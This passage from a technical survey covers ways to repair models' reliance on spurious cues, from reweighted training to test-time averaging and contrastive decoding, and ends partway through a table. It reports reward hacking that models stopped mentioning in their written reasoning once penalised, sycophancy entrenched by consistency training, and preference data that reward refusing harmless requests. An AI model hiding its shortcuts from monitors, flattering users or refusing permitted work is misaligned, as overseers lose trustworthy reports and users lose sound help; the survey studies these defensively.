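Suppose the full model has a loss of 0.5. If the text-only model's loss is 2, the pair has a weight of 0.8. If the text-only model's loss is 0.05, the weight is 0.09. Training therefore concentrates on pairs that can't be judged from the text alone. Just Train Twice uses a similar idea, but here the biased model is biased by design, so there is no need to guess how long to train it. The method doesn't require group labels or knowledge of specific cues, only a suspicion that text alone is enough.

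Average accuracy rose from 68.1% to 78.5% on unfamiliar datasets and fell from 91.4% to 90.2% on familiar ones. Smaller reward models, with two and four billion parameters, gained 6.4 and 6.8 points. Training the second model adds somewhat less than one full training run because it processes no image tokens, and the team discards it afterwards.

The researchers also used the reward models to pick the best of 64 answers from InternVL2-8B. The table gives GPT-4o's ratings on the MM-Vet and LLaVA-Bench benchmarks.

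| Reward model trained on | Ordinary training | Reweighted training |
|---|---|---|
| No selection | 43.4 / 73.3 | |
| VLFeedback | 49.0 / 80.5 | 50.2 / 84.7 |
| POVID | 46.7 / 69.6 | 47.3 / 73.8 |
| RLHF-V | 39.9 / 73.1 | 44.5 / 79.6 |

On MM-Vet, the ordinary RLHF-V model selected answers that were worse than an unselected one, despite using 64 times as much compute for generation. The reweighted version selected better answers. Reinforcement learning can go wrong in the same way because it also optimizes for whatever the reward model scores highly. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues described earlier, where the reward depended on the mismatch between question and image, reinforcement learning reduced reliance on the misleading text.

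### Inspecting preference data before training

These repairs work best when a team knows which traits its preference data reward. The simplest check is to count how often the preferred answer is longer, contains a list, or agrees with an opinion in the prompt. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) uses a sparse autoencoder to search for cues that nobody has listed. CAFT uses the same kind of network to split activations into features.

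They run the autoencoder on the preferred and rejected answers and group features that tend to appear together, such as those for religious texts. Then they sort the pairs into clusters by the features that appear in either answer. Because this step ignores which answer won, it doesn't build the result into the clusters. For each cluster *B* and feature group *R*, they compute

Δ = (mean of *u* inside *B*) − (mean of *u* outside *B*),

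where *u* measures how much more often the features in *R* appear in the preferred answer than in the rejected one. They keep results that have the same sign in two halves of the data. A language model describes each cluster in words, and a person decides which patterns are unwanted. A second version of the search groups the pairs by prompt instead, which can show, for example, that the data reward refusals of harmless requests.

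The researchers tested the predictions on Dolci, a public preference dataset, by training Llama-3.1-8B on it with DPO. The predicted feature changes accounted for 90% of the variation in the observed changes in the first version (*R*² = 0.9) and 58% in the second, where many prompt clusters contained only about 0.1% of the data. The search found pairs that reward compliance with unsafe requests, and the trained model did score lower on safety. It also became more likely to go along with users' speculative physics.

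These figures are for prompts from Dolci, and the same autoencoder made the predictions and measured the outcome. They don't show how well the method predicts behaviour on other prompts. The subtraction in Δ also gives a score of zero to any cue that is equally common among preferred answers in every cluster. Length could be such a cue, so a team should run the simple counts as well.

Once a team has found an unwanted concept, Bhalla and colleagues offer four ways to keep the model from learning it:

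- remove or downweight the examples, or just the tokens, that teach it
- ask for the concept in the training prompt and leave that request out later, so that the model links the concept to the request (*inoculation prompting*)
- push the model's activations towards the concept during training, so that the weights don't have to change to produce it
- subtract a score for the concept from the reward

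Removing tokens and adjusting the reward most consistently returned formatting habits, such as bold text and emojis, to their pre-DPO rates, and both generally preserved accuracy. Removing tokens worked less well for diffuse traits such as overconfidence, which are not tied to particular words. A team that knows the cues but has no autoencoder can still filter examples or subtract a length penalty from the reward.

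### Training for agreement between variants

*Consistency training* teaches a model to give the same answer to different versions of a question, or to agree with its own best attempt. It appeals to teams on a small budget because the model produces its own training targets. But like the invariance equation in the first section, it allows a model to give the same wrong answer every time.

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested seven such methods on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters that they had deliberately given one of four faults. In one case, restaurant reviews that mentioned "ambiance" tended to have particular ratings in training, and the test reversed this link. In another, users proposed answers to arithmetic problems, and the users' answers were always right in training. A model could therefore learn to confirm any answer. This is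 also a shortcut, although the paper classes it as *sycophancy*, or excessive agreement with the user.

Five of the methods generate answers for further training. The other two use pairs of prompts, one with a misleading cue and one without. *Bias-augmented consistency training* (BCT) trains the model to answer the prompt with the cue as it answers the clean one. *Activation consistency training* (ACT) instead trains the model's internal activations on the prompt with the cue to match those on the clean one. The last two columns show the average change in the fault rate, in percentage points.

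| Fault | Runs in which it became rarer | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting flaws in how a task is scored | 63% | −55.2 | −48.5 |
| Emergent misalignment | 72% | −17.2 | −17.5 |
| Reliance on a cue in restaurant reviews | 50% | +9.5 | −13.2 |
| Sycophancy | 25% | +18.8 | +10.0 |

Consistency training had no systematic effect on the restaurant-review shortcut. The shortcut weakened in half of 173 runs, and neither its rise with ACT nor its fall with BCT was statistically significant. The evidence that consistency training can entrench a shortcut comes from sycophancy, which increased in most runs. The models were already sycophantic, so the answers they generated as training targets were often sycophantic too.

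Africa and Mani found that sycophantic answers followed a rigid pattern of praise and confirmation, while attempts to exploit the scoring varied widely. Comparing variants preserves a consistent behavior but tends to eliminate an erratic one. Training on a single self-generated answer, without selection or refinement, left sycophancy almost unchanged (−0.7 points), so those two steps seem to cause much of the increase in sycophancy. The change also depended on the starting model, with sycophancy rising by 19.8 points in the base versions of Llama 3.1 and falling by 0.2 in the instruction-tuned ones.

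Before using consistency training, a team should check that the model's answers to clean prompts are correct. If they are, training the model to give the same answers to misleading prompts amounts to training on counterfactual edits. If they aren't, the team needs correct answers from another source. Removing the user's opinion from the query at inference time doesn't change the model's weights, so it cannot entrench the shortcut.

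### Penalising what a model writes about its shortcuts

In reinforcement learning, "shortcut" often means a way to earn the reward without doing the task as intended, such as writing code that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem. This is related to relying on a misleading cue in the input, but here the model exploits a gap in the reward, and the input may contain no such cue.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who judged the penalty by reading the reasoning would have overestimated its success. Google gives this result as an example of why it does not penalise what its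 models write in their reasoning.

The same risk applies to cues in the input. Rewarding explanations that don't mention length or the user's opinion could teach a model to hide these cues while still using them in its answers. The edit tests described earlier would reveal their effect.

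## Repair at the time of use, without training

Repairs at the time of use change the input or how a team uses the output, so the team can drop them immediately if they fail. They add work to each query and save money only below the break-even point. The table lists them roughly in order of cost.

| Repair | Extra work per query | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Warning in the prompt | A sentence or two of input | Queries only |
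| Batch calibration | None | Label probabilities for a batch of queries |
| Contextual calibration | Almost none, since one extra answer serves every query with the same prompt | Label probabilities |
| Rewriting the input | One rewrite | A cue that the rewriter can recognise |
| Contrastive decoding | A second run of the model for every token | Scores for all candidate tokens |
| Averaging over counterfactual edits | One edit and one answer for each further value of the cue | A known, editable cue |
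| Out-of-context prompting | Six rewrites and two further answers | A known, editable cue |

### A warning in the prompt

A warning such as "do not rely on stereotypes" takes almost no extra compute, but it doesn't specify what counts as relying on one. Prompts had inconsistent effects in Shortcut Suite and SpurLens. They clearly improved results on SpuriVerse, but in that test the cue is always misleading.

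Cotta and Maddison (2024), in *Test-Time Fairness and Robustness in Large Language Models*, tested six warnings from earlier research on nine tasks, such as deciding whether a comment is toxic. They measured bias as the difference in how often the model gave the positive answer for two groups, such as comments about Muslims and comments about Christians. Where the task called for it, they compared only examples with the same correct label. Across three models from 2023 and 2024, the best warning reduced bias in 14 of 27 combinations of task and model, about what chance would give. Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced it in 13. Newer models may follow warnings better, but a team should measure a warning's effect before relying on it.

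### Calibration

Some models favour one label whatever the input. *Contextual calibration* estimates this preference by running the prompt with "N/A" in place of the text. Suppose the model gives "positive" a probability of 0.7 and "negative" 0.3. For each later input, the method divides each label's probability by that label's "N/A" value and rescales the results to sum to one. A review that scored 0.6 for "positive" drops to 0.39, so its label changes to "negative".

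Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Batch Calibration*, point out that "N/A" is not always neutral. In a task with two sentences, the model may treat one "N/A" as implying the other, which makes it seem to prefer "entailment" more than it does. They instead average each label's log-probability over a batch of real, unlabelled queries and subtract that average from the label's score in every prediction, which requires no extra runs of the model.

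Neither calibration method can remove a shortcut that depends on the input. With two labels, each method adds the same amount to the *log-odds*, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), of every query, so the queries stay in the same order. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (Matton, Picard and colleagues, 2026) confirmed this with models fine-tuned to grade maths solutions. The user's stated opinion of a solution usually agreed with the right grade in the training data and usually disagreed with it in the test data. The models' AUROC, the probability that a correct solution gets a higher score than an incorrect one, was 0.062 both before and after either kind of calibration, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

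Calibrating separately for each value of the cue can help, but it creates a new problem for both methods. The batch version raised AUROC to 0.436 on the reversed test and 0.645 on a test where opinion and grade were unrelated. When nearly all the solutions with one opinion are wrong, their average score reflects their poor quality as well as the opinion, and the method subtracts both.

The contextual version did much better on a second task, telling paralegals from attorneys by their biographies, with gender as the cue. The researchers wrote ten biographies that gave no hint of the person's work, ran each in a male and a female version, and corrected for the difference. AUROC rose from 0.271 to 0.933, close to the 0.938 of models trained on balanced data. Those 20 runs serve all later queries, so the repair adds almost no computation. But it overcorrected, since AUROC was only 0.804 when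 gender pointed to the right answer. On maths grading, the same approach reached an AUROC of just 0.111.

### Rewriting the input

If the cue is a separate piece of text, the model can remove it before answering. In *System 2 Attention (is something you might need too)*, Weston and Sukhbaatar (2023) have the model extract the parts of the input that are relevant and free of the user's opinion, then answer from that extract alone.

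Llama-2-70B answered 62.8% of 200 factual questions correctly when the prompt included a remark such as "I think the answer is Johnny Depp but I'm really not sure". Its accuracy was 80.3% after the prompt was rewritten and 82.0% when the remark had never been there. On maths problems containing an irrelevant sentence about the same topic, rewriting the prompt raised accuracy from 51.7% to 61.3%.

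Rewriting also discards useful hints. The unrepaired model did better when the user suggested the right answer than when the user suggested nothing, and rewriting removed that advantage. The rewriter can also delete information the question needs. Weston and Sukhbaatar describe a version that keeps the original text beside the extract, but the cue then stays in the model's input. Longer inputs take more compute to rewrite, because the model has to write out everything it keeps. If the cue is in a fixed position, such as a field for the user's opinion, a program can delete it without that extra compute.

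### Averaging over edited queries

A cue such as the order of the options in a multiple-choice question cannot be deleted, because the options have to come in some order. One can instead ask the question in several orders and combine the answers. Four options have 24 possible orders, but four orders are enough to put each option in each position once. A program can reorder the options exactly, so this is one of the easiest forms of averaging to get right.

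Changing a person's gender throughout a biography is harder, because a model that swaps the pronouns may miss a first name or the name of a college. Cotta and Maddison's method, *out-of-context prompting*, therefore splits the edit into two steps. The model first rewrites the text to hide the cue, then rewrites it again to add a randomly chosen value of the cue, and then answers. It usually does this three times and takes a majority vote.

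The method reduced bias in 23 of the 27 combinations and had the lowest bias of any method in 20 of them. On average, it changed the F1 score, a measure of accuracy that accounts for unequal class sizes, by no more than 0.05. Each bias estimate used only 200 examples, so the count of 23 is more informative than any single result.

The method's guarantee is weaker than counterfactual invariance. Among examples that match on a chosen variable, such as the label, the distribution of answers should be the same for every value of the cue, but the answer to an individual query may still change when the cue does. When the true label is unavailable, the rewriting prompts include the model's first guess instead. If that guess relied on the shortcut, the rewritten text may preserve the error.

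### How much weight each edit should get

Out-of-context prompting gives every value of the cue the same weight. Matton and colleagues work out which weights are best in a specific causal setting. In this setting, the label, such as "paralegal", determines the relevant content of a text, such as the duties in a biography. The cue, such as gender, also affects the text. Label and cue are correlated, but among texts with the same label, the relevant content does not depend on the cue. Only the correlation between label and cue changes between training and use.

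Their method, *counterfactual test-time augmentation*, computes

*f*(*x*) = Σ *w*_s(*x*) *M*(*x*_s),

where *x*_s is the text with the cue set to *s*, *M* is the model's probability for the label, and the weights *w*_s sum to one. Let *f*\*(*x*) be the probability of the label given the content alone. If the model has learned the training distribution correctly, then

log-odds of *M*(*x*_s) = log-odds of *f*\*(*x*) + *λ*(*s*),

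*λ*(*s*) = ln [*P*(*s* | label) / *P*(*s* | other label)].

The cue thus shifts the log-odds by the same amount for every text.

Suppose that 95% of the paralegals in the training data are women and 95% of the attorneys are men. Based on its content alone, one biography has a 0.70 probability of being a paralegal's, which is 0.85 in log-odds. The model adds ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 to the log-odds if the biography is about a woman and subtracts the same amount if it is about a man. The probability of "paralegal" is therefore 0.98 for the woman and 0.11 for the man, although their careers are identical. The plain average of these two probabilities is 0.54.

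The best weight for each edit is the share of training texts with the same content that have the edit's cue value. Here that share is 0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.05 = 0.68 for women and 0.32 for men. The weighted average, 0.68 × 0.98 + 0.32 × 0.11, recovers 0.70.

The next table repeats the calculation for three biographies.

| Probability from the content | Version about a woman | Version about a man | Plain average |
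|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.07 | 0.52 |
| 0.70 | 0.98 | 0.11 | 0.54 |
| 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.66 |

Without a repair, the model ranks a woman with the weakest evidence (0.97) far above a man with the strongest (0.32). The plain average puts the biographies in the right order, as does any average with fixed weights, because every prediction in the sum rises as the evidence in the content gets stronger. But the probabilities are wrong, since 90% of the people who score 0.66 would be paralegals. This matters only to a team that acts on the probabilities rather than just the ranking.

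### Three weightings and how to choose between them

*Uniform* weighting is the plain average. *Neutral* weighting uses a single edit in which the cue is absent or noncommittal, so rewriting the input is a special case of it. *Model weighting* tries to estimate the best weights from the model itself, as

*w*_s(*x*) = *L*(*x*_s) / Σ *L*(*x*_s′),

where *L* is the probability that the model assigns to the text, found by multiplying its token probabilities, and the sum runs over all values of the cue. If most people with such a biography were women in training, the female version should look more probable to the model.

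Model weighting gives the best weights only if the model's probabilities for texts reflect the same training data as its answers and the edits differ in probability only because of the cue. A clumsy edit breaks the second condition because its low probability comes from its wording.

The researchers therefore run three tests on a batch of unlabelled queries, and use model weighting only if the batch passes all of them:

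- Changing the cue must shift the log-odds by at least 0.5 on average. Below that, all weightings give similar answers and there is little to gain from estimating weights.
- The median weight on any one value of the cue must not exceed 0.8. If the male version nearly always gets most of the weight, the editor may simply write better male versions.
- The weights must follow the content, with a rank correlation of at least 0.5. In the example, biographies that look more like a paralegal's should put more weight on the female version.

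The Select-CTTA procedure uses the plain average if any test fails. Matton and colleagues set the thresholds before running the experiments. The fallback makes sense because the plain average keeps the best ranking in theory, while errors in the estimated weights can spoil it.

### Results when the cue is reversed

The experiments used six models with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters from the Gemma 3, Mistral and Qwen 2.5 families. The researchers fine-tuned each model either on all tokens in the training examples or on the answer alone, and also tested it without fine-tuning. In the fine-tuning data, the cue appeared with one label 95% of the time, and the test data reversed this pattern. The table gives average AUROC.

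| Method | Maths, all tokens | Maths, answer only | Maths, untrained | Occupation, all tokens | Occupation, answer only | Occupation, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 0.062 | 0.077 | 0.113 | 0.271 | 0.378 | 0.762 |
| Out-of-context prompting | – | – | 0.552 | – | – | 0.777 |
| Neutral (cue removed) | 0.659 | 0.662 | 0.619 | 0.919 | 0.942 | 0.785 |
| Uniform | 0.700 | 0.676 | 0.609 | 0.913 | 0.945 | 0.792 |
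| Model weighting | 0.745 | 0.654 | 0.621 | 0.930 | 0.814 | 0.793 |
| Select-CTTA | 0.725 | 0.676 | 0.609 | 0.930 | 0.945 | 0.792 |
| Training on balanced data | 0.688 | 0.791 | – | 0.938 | 0.945 | – |

Averaging removed most of the damage in every setting where the damage was large. Even without fine-tuning, the models followed the user's opinion on maths (AUROC 0.113), so the researchers' fine-tuning did not create this shortcut. Gender affected the models without fine-tuning much less, and averaging gained only three points there.

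Model weighting worked best after training on all tokens, which teaches the model the probabilities of the texts as well as the answers. After training on the answer alone, model weighting did worse than the plain average, especially on occupations. The tests for choosing a weighting don't use labels or information about the training, but they usually identified the better option.

On maths, Select-CTTA beat balanced training by 0.725 to 0.688 when the models trained on all tokens. Matton and colleagues suggest that the estimated weights carry information about the right label. But balanced training on the answer alone scored higher, at 0.791, so it is the better choice for a team that can train.

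AUROC also makes the maths results look more useful than they are. After training on the answer alone, Select-CTTA graded only 52.1% of solutions correctly, compared with 71.5% for balanced training and 50% for guessing. The design of the cue probably explains much of this. In the training data, users said "I'm unsure" about 47.5% of correct solutions but only 2.5% of incorrect ones. They said "I think this solution is correct" at the same rates. Two of the three edits therefore push the model towards "correct". By the formula above, a solution with a 20% chance of being correct would get a plain average of 0.56 and be graded correct.

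This also shows that a cue that sounds neutral can still bias the model. A team that knows roughly what share of solutions are correct could move the cut-off to match that share. This makes use of the good ranking and needs no new answers. On occupations, where the two edits push in opposite directions, Select-CTTA labelled 84.8% and 86.8% of biographies correctly after the two kinds of training, about the same as balanced training.

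When the cue still pointed to the right answer, averaging lowered AUROC after all-token training from 0.961 to 0.725 on maths and from 0.988 to 0.921 on occupations. Averaging did no harm when the training data contained no correlation between cue and label. It is therefore a reasonable precaution against a suspected shortcut, but it can greatly reduce AUROC if the correlation is real and will last.

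### What averaging requires

The team has to know the cue and list its values, and an editor has to be able to change the cue without changing the evidence. Model weighting requires the probabilities of the input tokens, which few hosted models return. The plain average requires only label probabilities, which can be estimated from repeated answers if the interface does not return them.

A simple program made the maths edits, so each query needed only two extra answers. For biographies, Claude Opus wrote each edit and Claude Sonnet checked it, with one attempt at correction. The editor writes a whole biography while the classifier produces one letter, so the edit probably takes far more compute than the extra answer. A team with the budget for these edits should also ask the editing model to classify the original biography, which the paper doesn't test.

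The occupation test may have been easier to repair than real biographies would be. To reverse the cue, the researchers had to change the person's gender in at least 456 of the 582 test biographies, and they used the same editor that later made the repairs. At test time, the editor was therefore often undoing its own changes.

If an average isn't worth the extra compute, removing the cue is a good alternative. It needs only one answer, and its AUROC was within about four points of the plain average's in all six columns.

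### Contrastive decoding for images

Editing an image is harder than editing text, so *contrastive decoding* degrades the image instead. *MAD* (2026) explains that a token the image supports should lose much of its score when the image is degraded, while a token that comes from a spurious correlation should keep most of its score. Subtracting the scores for the degraded image from those for the original should therefore favour what is in the picture.

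Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*, add random noise to the image and score each candidate token *y* as

(1 + *α*) *ℓ*(*y* | image) − *α* *ℓ*(*y* | noisy image),

where *ℓ* is the model's raw score before conversion to a probability and *α* sets the strength. One of their examples is a photograph of a black banana, for which noise makes "yellow" and "green" more likely. Suppose "yellow" scores 3.0 with the clear image and 2.8 with the noisy one, while "black" scores 2.5 and 0.5. With *α* = 1, "yellow" ends at 3.2 and "black" at 4.5, so the answer becomes right.

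The subtraction can also promote absurd tokens that scored very low with the noisy image. A *plausibility constraint* prevents this by excluding any token whose original probability is below a set fraction, usually a tenth, of the most likely token's.

Later versions change what the model compares against. M3ID compares against predictions made without an image, according to *Delve into Visual Contrastive Decoding for Hallucination Mitigation of Large Vision-Language Models* (2024). *Contrast Where It Matters* (2026) builds the second image around the visual evidence relevant to the question. Most versions roughly double the computation per token.

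Leng and colleagues reported gains of up to 7.4 points in F1 on POPE's yes-or-no questions about objects. Their baseline sampled each token according to its probability. *Greedy decoding*, which always takes the most likely token, is the natural choice for such questions and usually does better than sampling.

In *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, Yin, Si and Wang (2025) repeated the comparison with greedy decoding. A model given a noisy image mostly answers "no", so subtracting its scores pushes the final answer towards "yes". On one part of POPE, where LLaVA-1.5-7B answered "yes" too rarely, accuracy rose from 87.1% to 88.6%. On another, where it already answered "yes" too often, accuracy fell from 80.9% to 78.0%. Answering "yes" whenever the probabilities of "yes" and "no" were close gave 89.6% on the first part, without a second image.

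In *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (July 2026), Bendre, Gupta and colleagues measured how the noisy-image contrast changed LLaVA's answers to questions on which it had wrongly reported an object. The contrast pushed the answer further towards "yes" in 96.5% of these cases. They also counted captions that mentioned an absent object.

| Decoding | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
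|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 57.4% | 31.2% | 33.5% |
| Sampling with noisy-image contrast | 57.2% | 28.8% | 33.5% |
| Sampling with the plausibility constraint alone | 53.4% | 23.5% | 29.7% |
| Greedy | 50.0% | 22.8% | 29.4% |

The constraint worked better alone than with the contrast, and greedy decoding worked best. When Bendre and colleagues replaced the contrast with random numbers of a similar size, LLaVA's rate fell to 51.4%. These comparisons don't combine the contrast with greedy decoding. When Yin and colleagues combined them, the share of captions that mentioned absent objects rose from 21.6% to 25.4%.

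Newer variants may work better. In *CONCOR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) asked models to pick which of five objects appears in a photograph. For each question, they also checked whether the contrast had raised the correct object's score relative to the others. The table gives results for LLaVA-1.5-7B, which scored 71.1% without contrast.

| What the method compares against | Contrast favoured the true object | Accuracy, *α* = 1 | Accuracy, *α* = 3 |
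|---|---|---|---|
| A noisy image | 41.6% | 69.2% | 63.3% |
| A misleading instruction (ICD) | 93.6% | 77.5% | 83.2% |
| The least important parts of the image (SID) | 74.7% | 81.5% | 77.2% |
| Image features altered according to attention (AvisC) | 98.3% | 83.1% | 87.2% |

Raising *α* strengthens the contrast without changing its direction, so it helped the two methods that nearly always favoured the true object and hurt the others. The misleading instruction did not work reliably across models, and it lowered InstructBLIP-7B's accuracy from 47.2% to 41.7%. SID and AvisC improved accuracy in all eight combinations of model and question type.

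SID did poorly in the study by Bendre and colleagues, perhaps because of the form of the questions. Pushing a model towards "yes" changes its answer to a yes-or-no question, but if a method raises the scores of all five objects equally, their order stays the same.

The *CONCOR* results have the same weakness as the original results, since the main comparison uses sampled answers and includes no greedy baseline. If the spoiled input only weakens the model's preferences, subtracting the scores it produces exaggerates those preferences, and sampling then behaves more like greedy decoding. Some of AvisC's gain may come from this. A team with an open-weight LMM should first switch to greedy decoding, which adds no computation, and run the model a second time per token only if the contrast still improves accuracy on images where the cue misleads.

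## Checking what a repair has damaged

A repair can close the gap on one cue and widen it on another, lower accuracy elsewhere, or wear off after more training. A team can test for these problems in order and stop at the first failure:

1. Measure the group gap on the cue that the repair targets, along with the accuracy on each side of the gap.
2. Measure the gap on every other cue that the team knows of.
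3. Measure accuracy on ordinary inputs.
4. Run benchmarks of general ability, including tasks that have nothing to do with the repair.
5. Train the model further, as the team expects to do in practice, and repeat the other tests.

The team should run the same tests on the unrepaired model and decide in advance how large a drop in performance it will accept. If the repair is applied at the time of use, the team should test again whenever the provider updates the model.

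Even the test of the targeted cue can mislead if the team looks only for a smaller gap, because a repair can reverse the bias, and a gap of −20 points is as bad as one of +20. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that attempts to stop reward models from favouring long answers can make them prefer concise wrong answers to correct ones.

### When one cue takes over from another

Li, Evtimov and colleagues (*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, 2023) named the problem of substitution after the arcade game in which hitting one mole makes another pop up. They trained classifiers to tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. Each car was pasted onto a street or country background, with a second object such as a fire hydrant or a cow beside it. The background and the object each matched the car's class independently in 95% of the training images, so both matched in 90.25% and neither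 matched in 0.25%.

The table gives accuracy on the training mixture, then how many points lower accuracy was when one or both cues misled.

| Method | Cues labelled in training | Accuracy | Background misleads | Object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 97.6% | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO | Both | 91.6% | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| Group DRO | Background | 96.0% | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
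| Group DRO | Object | 95.7% | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Just Train Twice, one pass first | None | 95.9% | 8.1 | 13.3 | 40.1 |
| Just Train Twice, two passes first | None | 94.6% | 23.3 | 5.3 | 52.1 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | None | 96.7% | 2.1 | 2.7 | 5.9 |

Group DRO with labels for one cue more than doubled the accuracy drop on the other. Just Train Twice uses no cue labels in training, but it also improves results on one cue and worsens them on the other. Which results worsen depends on the length of the first run, because the ordinary model's errors mostly reflect whichever cue it relies on when that run ends. After one pass through the data, that model's predictions matched the background 82.6% of the time and the object 60.6%. After two passes, both figures were about 71%.

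Last Layer Ensemble, the paper's method, trains one final layer on images with swapped backgrounds, another on images with swapped objects, and a third on the originals. A classifier predicts which kind of change an image shows and weights the layers accordingly. The method needs no cue labels, but someone has to know both cues and be able to edit them.

Worst-group accuracy would not have shown that the model had substituted one shortcut for another. With only the background labelled, group DRO raised accuracy from about 29% to 40% on images where both cues mislead, but lowered it from about 87% to 69% on images where only the object misleads.

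### Why a gap can widen

In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) explains this pattern with a linear model in which the proper evidence and each cue have a fixed strength. The model adds the strengths of those that point to the right answer, subtracts the strengths of the others, and is right if the total is above zero. Suppose the proper evidence has strength 2, the background 3 and the object 2.5.

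| What misleads | Sum before the repair | Sum after removing the background's influence |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.5 | 4.5 |
| Background | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Object | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| Both | −3.5 | −0.5 |

The lowest sum rises from −3.5 to −0.5, but the model now fails when only the object misleads, because the background no longer outweighs the object. The object's strength hasn't changed, so a wider gap doesn't prove that the model relies more on the second cue. The gaps that Li and colleagues report could come from greater reliance on that cue or from the weakening of a cue that offset it, and the damage to users is the same in both cases.

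Alavi found the predicted pattern in bird photographs that contained two cues, the background and a watermark. Removing reliance on the background lowered accuracy on photographs where only the watermark was misleading from 97.3% to 93.5%, but worst-group accuracy rose from 66.5% to 93.4%. Dealing with both cues raised it to 98.2%.

Redundant cues are also easy to miss when a team edits them one at a time, because the remaining cues can keep the answer unchanged. In an experiment with eight planted cues, a test that counted changed answers found none of them in three of five runs. Measuring how far each edit moved the model's score revealed all eight. The test of untargeted cues should record probabilities where possible and include some inputs where several cues are misleading at once.

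### Substitution in language models

In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B using reinforcement learning, with a penalty for every token the model wrote. With the strongest penalty, the average answer shrank from 204 tokens to 170, and accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change. But the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. The same training without the penalty left confidence and factual accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the changes. Some of the lost accuracy may have come directly from writing less, but a test of length alone would have missed the loss either way.

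They also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can reliably distinguish a successful repair from substitution, even if the true quality of every answer is known. The new bias appears in the answers the model writes after training against the repaired reward. A team that repairs a reward model should therefore test it by using it in a short training run, or to pick the best of several answers, and inspecting the results. Lamparth and colleagues recommend running this test with two different starting models and tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy. None of the 30 published repairs they surveyed came with enough evidence to rule out substitution.

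*No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (Chand, Baca and Ferrara, 2025) tested four techniques for reducing stereotypes about gender, race, religion or profession, targeting one category at a time, in ten models with one to seven billion parameters. The score for the targeted category improved significantly in 20.6% of cases, and scores for the other categories worsened significantly in 31.5%. But the score combines stereotyping with coherence, so a model that becomes less coherent also scores lower. Some of these losses are probably general damage rather than increased stereotyping, which is a good reason to report ordinary ability separately from each gap.

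Prompts can shift errors too. *Beacon* (2025) tested a prompt warning Llama 3.1 8B against emotional framing, the model's most common type of sycophantic error. Accuracy fell from 88.0% to 78.7%. Emotional framing remained the main problem, and a type of error that had not appeared before made up 31% of the errors. These percentages would fit 16 errors on 75 questions, so the new type may account for only five answers.

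Reducing a model's reliance on one cue could also reduce its reliance on others. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) traced how hints towards a wrong option, such as "I think the answer is B", affect multiple-choice answers. In most of the models tested, four types of hint worked largely through the same few attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. A repair aimed at those heads might weaken the effect of all four. Since a repair can increase or decrease reliance on cues it doesn't target, its effect on them has to be measured.

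### Repairing several shortcuts without naming them

In *MiMu*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) try to avoid substitution by discouraging narrow attention in general. They first train a model with an extra penalty for confident mistakes. A second model of the same design then learns from the labels and the first model's predictions, while the method hides a random 10% to 20% of the positions it attends to. Another loss term keeps the second model's attention to the remaining positions similar to the first model's. A final step adjusts the second model's probabilities to match how often it is right.

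The text results are for BERT, and the image results are for a large vision transformer.

| Test | Ordinary training | MiMu |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI, two ordinary test sets | 84.2% / 83.4% | 83.2% / 83.8% |
| Word-overlap test of McCoy and colleagues | 61.5% | 70.7% |
| Overlapping sentences with the same meaning | 85.2% | 69.8% |
| Overlapping sentences with different meanings | 23.2% | 54.6% |
| Objects on random backgrounds | 77.1% | 80.2% |
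| Objects with random watermarks | 73.6% | 80.4% |
| Objects with both | 74.2% | 78.7% |

On images, MiMu raised accuracy for each cue and for the two together, with no sign that the model had replaced one cue with the other. On the overlapping sentences, it cut the accuracy gap between the groups from 62 points to 15, but about a third of that reduction came from lower accuracy on the easy group. An older method that reweights examples using known word-overlap cues scored 89.2% and 50.6% on the two groups, a better average than MiMu's, but it did worse than MiMu on one of the ordinary MNLI sets, at 81.2%. MiMu makes sense when the cues are unknown, and a team should plan for at least two training runs.

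### Forgetting in multimodal models

Measuring accuracy on ordinary inputs would expose a loss like the one in SpuriVerse, but it covers only the task the repair was meant for. Checking general ability requires tests on other tasks. *How To Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills?* (Zhu, Gong and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned LMMs on five skills in sequence: identifying birds, counting, answering medical questions, reading text in images and telling the time. It also tracked performance on eight benchmarks outside the training, covering diagrams, charts, documents and general visual questions.

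The recipes that limited forgetting update only some of the matrices in each layer of the language model. Each layer has an attention block, which gathers information from other tokens, and a feed-forward block, which computes

*W*_down(*φ*(*W*_gate *x*) ⊙ *W*_up *x*),

where *φ* is a fixed non-linear function and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The gate and up matrices detect patterns in the input *x*, and the down matrix writes the result back into the model's running representation. One recipe trains only the attention block's four matrices. The other trains the gate and up matrices and freezes the down matrix.

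Each cell below shows the average gain on a skill just after training on it, then the change on the eight other benchmarks at the end of the sequence, in points.

| Part trained | LLaVA-OneVision | LLaVA-NeXT | Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
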